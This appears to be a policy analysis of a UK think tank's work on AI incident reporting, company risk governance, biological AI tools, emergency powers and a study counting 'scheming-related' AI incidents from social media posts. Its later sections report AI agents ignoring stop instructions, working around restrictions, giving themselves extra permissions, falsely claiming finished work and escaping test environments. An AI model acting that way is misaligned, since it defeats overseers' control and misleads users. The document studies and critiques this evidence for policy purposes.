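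The case for a reporting system rests partly on the claim that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents since 2014. That number shows that failures are common, but a count of news stories also rises when journalists become more interested in AI, so it would be a poor guide to whether systems were getting safer. This is a reason to collect better data.

Shaffer Shane made three recommendations to DSIT. The first was to create a system for public bodies to report failures in their own use of AI, perhaps by extending the existing standard under which they publish details of their algorithms. The second was to ask regulators and outside experts where the worst gaps were. The third was to build a team in DSIT that could monitor and investigate incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database.

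The order is sensible because ministers can tell departments to report their own failures without a new law, whereas a company has an obvious reason to keep quiet about an embarrassing one. The proposal left the question of companies' incentives to the consultation. The proposal also covered events too different for one database to handle well. An unfair benefits decision needs an appeal and a correction, while an attempt to make a weapon needs the police within hours.

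DSIT does not appear to have adopted any of the three recommendations. The closest the government has come is supporting the Centre's own Loss of Control Observatory, which covers only part of the first kind of incident on Shaffer Shane's list.

### Risk governance inside AI companies

The Centre also applied the three lines model, its main idea for reforming Whitehall, to AI companies. According to its *Our Work*, the Centre hoped its spring 2024 brief for DSIT would inform future regulation and improve companies' practices in the meantime.

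Robinson and Ginns wrote the Centre's report *Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies*. According to a chatbot's summary, which the blogger Pascal posted in *GPT-4o*, companies had adopted some good practices, such as safety evaluations, but managed risk in an ad hoc and fragmented way. In the proposed structure, the teams that build and sell a model would be responsible for its risks. A central risk team under a Chief Risk Officer would challenge their decisions, and internal auditors would check whether the whole process worked.

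If a product team skipped a safety test to save time, the risk team could object before the model was released. If the risk team gave in, the auditors could later tell the board that the company had broken its own policy.

The model works only if the board wants to hear bad news. A board desperate to beat a competitor could overrule its risk officer and ignore its auditors. Judging by the summary, Robinson and Ginns saw this problem, since they also proposed legal duties to have a risk office, internal and external audits, an annual statement on resilience and a protected channel for staff to raise concerns. The AI bill that Labour proposed after its election would have been the natural place for such duties.

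Twelve companies have since published safety frameworks, following the Seoul summit of 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses risk governance as one of four areas. Internal audit has developed more slowly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers had paid comparatively little attention to how companies should organise internal assurance. The Centre was therefore early with this idea, although no public evidence shows that its brief changed DSIT's policy or any company's structure.

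### AI tools for biology

The government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, covered only general-purpose models and left out powerful specialist systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The Centre's biosecurity team worked on the gap that this created. In March 2024, Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, made three recommendations about AI tools trained on biological data, which speed up research but could also help someone develop a weapon:

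1. AISI should regularly assess the risks from these tools by reviewing the scientific literature and consulting experts.
2. AISI and UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science, should support research into technical safeguards. A tool might refuse requests about the most dangerous pathogens, for example, or limit some functions to approved users.
3. DSIT should write guidelines for responsible development, and ask developers to follow them voluntarily at first.

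They did not ask for regulation yet, because nobody understood the risks well enough to decide which tools a law should cover.

The first recommendation departed from the government's usual method. For general-purpose models, AISI relied on evaluations, which test a model directly. Smith and colleagues argue for risk assessments instead in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*. Chatbots are alike enough that similar tests work on many of them, but biological tools do such different jobs that a test for one may be meaningless for another. For instance, a test of a protein design tool gives no information about a tool that assembles genomes.

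Deciding which tools to test is also hard. A few large companies build the leading general-purpose models, and the computing power used in training helps to identify those models. But many kinds of universities and companies build biological tools, and some of the best need fairly little computing power. Testing can also be dangerous, since a realistic test might produce information that the government wants to keep from attackers.

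A literature review is cheaper than testing tools directly and can cover many more of them. If it identifies a risky group of tools, the government can then decide whether direct tests are worth the cost and danger. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* likewise calls recurring literature reviews "a natural first step". But a review covers only published work, so the government could miss a private tool or learn of a new capability months late.

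The line between general and specialist AI has also become less clear since 2024. The Centre had argued, in part, that biological tools took considerable technical skill to use. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discusses general-purpose agents that can operate such tools as part of a longer task. These agents may supply some of the skill a user lacks. If so, reviewing each tool on its own would understate the risk. The case for testing agents and tools together is now stronger than when the Centre wrote.

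### Did AI displace the other work?

AI was already prominent in 2021, when *Future Proof* contained about as many proposals on AI as on biosecurity. As a rough measure of what changed afterwards, the table counts the policy papers, posts, evidence and press articles in the Centre's lists of posts and its spring 2024 update, over two periods of similar length.

| Area | August 2022 to February 2023 | October 2023 to May 2024 |
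|---|---|---|
| AI | 4 | 4 |
| Biosecurity | 2 | 4, of which 3 were about AI |
| Risk management | 3 | 3 |

The AI team published no more than before, but items about AI rose from four out of nine to seven out of eleven because the biosecurity team had started writing about it. These numbers are small and exclude private advice. The private work also suggests that work on AI had spread beyond the AI team, since the Centre listed its DSIT brief on company risk under both AI and risk management.

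There is no sign in the Centre's staffing that AI work displaced biosecurity work. By spring 2024, four people had signed its biosecurity papers and three had signed its AI papers. The whole organisation was growing, so it could add AI specialists without losing other specialists. The Open Philanthropy grant cannot explain the growing focus on AI, because it came only in August 2024.

Two of the Centre's three items on risk management in the later period were a magazine article and a letter to a newspaper, while the earlier three included a set of policy proposals and evidence to Parliament. When Ginns joined in 2022, the Centre listed its three pillars as biosecurity, AI and risk management systems, in that order. In its notice for the 2023 annual report, preserved on Longterm Wiki, the Centre wrote of a chance to shape "the course of AI and biosecurity". By March 2026, it was describing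 its purpose as resilience to "extreme AI and biological risk" in a job advert on its *News* page.

Recruitment followed the same pattern. Between April 2025 and October 2026 the Centre advertised five roles specific to AI and four specific to biosecurity, but none in risk management policy. Some of the Centre's risk management expertise had moved into the AI work, as Ginns's report with Robinson shows. The shift probably weakened the campaign to reform Whitehall itself.

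## 2025 and 2026: emergency powers and the monitoring of AI incidents

Labour came to power planning an AI bill, but more than a year later ministers had announced neither its contents nor a date for consultation. On 30 September 2025 the Centre published *Preparing for AI security incidents*, by Tommy Shaffer Shane, by then its director of AI policy. The report made 34 proposals, which the Centre hoped would go into the bill. According to TIME, the Centre timed the report for Labour's annual conference and showed it to the magazine first.

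### The emergency powers proposal

If attackers used an AI model to disable part of the electricity grid, officials would want to know which model it was and whether others were using it the same way. They might also want the developer to block certain requests, or to withdraw the model for a few days. Shaffer Shane argued that the government had no dependable legal way to demand any of this. It would have to rely on companies' voluntary promises and on laws that are 20 or 50 years old. (The Civil Contingencies Act, the UK's main emergency law, dates from 2004.) He told TIME that ministers might pull these levers in a crisis and find them "not really attached to anything".

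According to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary, the report proposed that in an emergency ministers could demand information from AI companies, give them binding instructions and, where needed, limit the use of a model. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. The Centre's 2024 proposal on incident reporting had started with public bodies and left companies for later. The new powers depend on reporting by companies, because ministers cannot order a company to contain a failure they don't know about.

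The Centre took its framework from biological security. Government would gather information about threats (anticipation), ensure that companies and departments manage known risks (prevention), run regular exercises with leading AI companies (preparation) and use the new powers in a crisis (response). A national AI Security Strategy, like the Biological Security Strategy, would coordinate this work and make someone accountable for it. Officials had carried out little of the 2018 strategy before Covid-19, so the precedent is mixed.

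The proposal was also a retreat from the Centre's 2024 aim of shaping how companies control risk before they release a model. Shaffer Shane told TIME that emergency preparedness meant "accepting that you're not going to have those types of interventions", and that dangerous models would spread more widely than anyone would ideally want. The reason was mostly political. The European Union's AI Act regulates individual models, and by 2025 the US government treated such rules as hostile to American business. An emergency law requires much less of companies until something goes wrong. The Centre didn't abandon prevention, but it no longer put it first.

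### Would the powers work?

The main argument for the powers is that Parliament may be too slow. It can pass a law within days, as it did in March 2020, but an attack by AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) might do its damage in hours. The government has since accepted this point in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which warned that an incident involving agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually deal with.

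The powers would work best on a model that runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer can change or withdraw it for everyone at once. They would be much less effective on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that such models are difficult to control after release, and that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside UK jurisdiction.

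A foreign company might still obey a British order because it wants to keep its British customers. But the commentator Elle Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the UK may need the company more than the company needs it. The UK has no general-purpose AI developer, and it needs the newest foreign models to find software flaws before attackers do. Smith cites GovAI research that found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU.

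Those delays happened without a UK frontier AI law, so they are little evidence of what an emergency power would do. A power that ministers use only in a crisis should deter companies less than compulsory tests before every release. But a vague power could deter them nearly as much, because no company could predict when a minister would use it. Clear thresholds, time limits and a right of appeal would help.

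Switching off a model could also cause a second emergency if hospitals or utilities depend on it. After members of the House of Lords called for a "kill switch", Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* the related objection that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. This dependence seems a better argument for the Centre's exercises than against the emergency powers it proposes, because officials who have rehearsed a shutdown will know which services would fail.

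### UK legislation in December 2026

The Centre's stated aim was frontier AI legislation by the end of 2026. In early December the UK still had no dedicated law. Parliament had instead been debating AI through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services and their digital suppliers.

The first attempts to extend the bill came from outside the government. In February the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer moved an amendment that would have required incident reports to include any new kind of failure involving AI (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). *Alex Sobel's amendment*, a more drastic proposal from a Labour MP in May, would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* said the amendment targets a "catastrophic risk" to lives,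 essential services or national security. TechRound reported that operators would get notice where possible, could go to the High Court, and would need monitoring and other safeguards before reopening.

ControlAI hosts the amendment's text, so that group's campaign probably influenced it more than the Centre did. The amendment also works differently from the Centre's proposal. A minister could shut down a system running in Britain even if its developer refused to help, but closing a data centre would also cut off unrelated customers, and a model running abroad would keep running.

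*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that in early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. On 12 October the government said it would consider how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and that officials were working out how to respond to incidents involving agents. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

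A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI cyber incidents. Consultation and detailed regulations would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Elle Smith read the clause as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. For example, if an energy company used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Smith also complained that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the clause, which is a serious objection because the power is so broad.

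The debate over AI legislation continued after the amendment. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The ten gaps it identified included statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to halt deployment, all close to what the Centre had requested a year earlier. On 7 December Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had rejected a UK AI law because it could cut Britain off from the newest models. This is hard to reconcile with Narayan's promise eight weeks earlier. Breese (2026) had already described the government, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

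The Centre has therefore almost certainly missed its target, although parts of its agenda have reached a government amendment and an official work programme. How much of that is the Centre's doing is doubtful, because others were asking for similar things:

- Ortega (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposed a compulsory incident regime six months before the Centre's report.
- Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, made the case for emergency protocols two months before it.
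- Chatham House (2026) called for shutdown protocols and for crisis channels between governments, like the "red phones" of the Cold War.
- California, New York and the EU already require incident reports, according to The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance.

Events probably mattered more than any of these papers. The MPs' report mentions recent cases in which AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems.

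### Work abroad and on loss of control

Reynolds's objection makes the international part of the Centre's strategy more important, because if no country will act alone, British advice has to influence several governments at once. The Centre's *Securing a seat at the table* (December 2025) covers how the UK could "strengthen and differentiate its voice" in international discussions of AI, in the words of Longterm Wiki's *AI*, a copy of the Centre's AI page. The UK will have an opportunity to do this in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency, and the Commons committee has asked for evidence on a global AI safety convention that year.

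A month earlier, the biosecurity team had tried to influence rules abroad more directly by giving evidence on the planned European Biotech Act. The UK's guidance on screening DNA orders is voluntary. A binding EU rule would cover suppliers in 27 countries without the Centre having to wait for those countries to copy Britain.

In February 2026 the Centre published two pieces on loss of control on consecutive days. *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control* covered the government's role. The other introduced a prototype of the Loss of Control Observatory, which is relevant to that role because a government can respond only to incidents it knows about.

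### How the Observatory counted incidents

The first full results came in April 2026 from Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, so a system has to depart from what its users or developers want and also hide the fact. Researchers had already seen such behaviour in experiments. Critics replied that some experiments were artificial or encouraged the behaviour, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Shaffer Shane and his co-authors therefore looked for cases that ordinary users had posted on X, in four steps:

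1. **Collection.** Software gathered 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI alongside a word that suggested misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat.
2. **Screening.** A cheap language model removed posts that clearly had nothing to do with scheming and kept doubtful ones. This left 183,420. The paper's abstract calls them transcripts, but its glossary defines them as reports that "may or may not be credible".
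3. **Scoring.** A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot for which scheming-related behaviour was a likelier explanation than an ordinary error. The model had instructions to choose the lower score when unsure. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. **Removal of duplicates.** Software grouped posts that described the same event, and a further review corrected the larger groups. One widely shared case accounted for 112 posts. The final count was 698 incidents.

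The 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a looser category than scheming, because a post could qualify by showing either misalignment or concealment. Most of the evidence was only moderate. 516 incidents scored 5, 30 scored higher than 6, and none scored 9.

In typical cases, agents ignored instructions to stop, worked around restrictions, gave themselves extra permissions or claimed to have finished work they had not done. The highest-scoring agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The study found no catastrophic incidents and no cases of models deliberately failing tests or faking good values during training. The researchers think those two behaviours were absent because they are specific to testing and training. Most of the harm was minor or reversible, although some users permanently lost data. The researchers concede that limited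 ability, such as misreading an instruction, may explain the more severe cases better than scheming does.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Their agreement was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Claude's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77, the highest of nine models.

This is encouraging, but 52 posts are too few to rule out a serious problem. Only about one in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more. If Claude had wrongly passed one in 500 of the posts that should have failed, it would have produced about 365 false reports, or two fifths of the 895. A test on 52 posts could easily miss an error that rare. Human reviewers could settle the question by checking a random sample of the 895.

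### Testing the rise

The paper's best-known finding is that monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the first and last 32 days of the period, and used two other counts to check whether the rise came only from people talking more about AI.

| Measure | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
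| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

Two standard statistical tests on the daily counts showed that chance could not plausibly explain the difference. Incidents per screened post also nearly tripled, so incidents rose much faster than discussion did. A trend fitted to all 152 days showed growth of about 47 per cent a month. Controlling for the number of posts on the subject reduced the daily growth coefficient from 0.013 to 0.008, which is roughly 27 per cent a month. Growing discussion therefore accounts for a good part of the trend but not all of it. A version of the model that allows for more uneven daily counts gave a weaker but still statistically significant result (p = 0.006).

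None of these tests controls for how much people used AI agents. Several popular coding agents and more capable models came out during those five months. If five times as many people gave an agent access to their files, there could be five times as many incidents without any change in how the agents behave. The researchers accept this, and add that people may also have become more likely to report what they saw. To measure a model's tendency to scheme, they would need to know how often it could have schemed and did not, and AI companies are best placed to supply that number.

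### What users' posts can show

One well-documented post is enough to show that a behaviour happens outside the laboratory, and this is the paper's most secure result. Estimating a rate from posts is much harder. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that the true rate is almost certainly higher than in their data, because many programmers cannot share their employers' work and less technical users may not notice anything odd. This is convincing for the total number of incidents, but it doesn't show that incidents are common per hour of use, since people post about the session in which an agent deleted their files and not the hundreds in which it did as they asked.

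The authors also admit that some posts may be fake or exaggerated. They told the scoring model to mark down jokes, promotions and unclear cases, and they recommend combining posts with experiments and companies' own records. They compare their method to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. No single report is fully reliable, but a sudden cluster shows investigators where to look. The comparison suits an early warning system, but it gives less support to a headline figure for growth, because a change in who reports can be mistaken for a change in the incidents themselves.

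The Observatory's other advantage is speed. Existing incident databases rely heavily on news stories and can take weeks to add a case. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, contained only a small fraction of the incidents in the study. The EU's AI Act gives companies two to 15 days to report a serious incident. A system that scans public posts could raise an alarm within minutes, the sort of warning that ministers with emergency powers would need.

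### Evidence and publicity

The Centre used to argue mostly from other people's data. Its 2024 case for incident reporting, for instance, relied on a count of news stories. With the Observatory it produces its own evidence, funded by AISI's Challenge Fund. This is a new kind of work for the Centre, but it fits the existing strategy because it gives officials evidence they lack and supports a proposal the Centre was already making. It is also easier to check than private advice, since the paper includes the full scoring instructions and the main search terms, so a sceptic could repeat much of the count.

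Publicity is riskier, though an exclusive in TIME during a party conference can bring a subject to a minister's attention when private briefings may not. Journalists tend to drop the qualifications. The News International headlined a 2026 story "AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn", although the Observatory counts what people report, and few of the cases in its first study came close to a real loss of control. The Centre also has a stake in the figures, because rising numbers strengthen its case for new laws. If they turned out to be inflated, officials who rely on the Centre's advice might start to doubt the rest of it.
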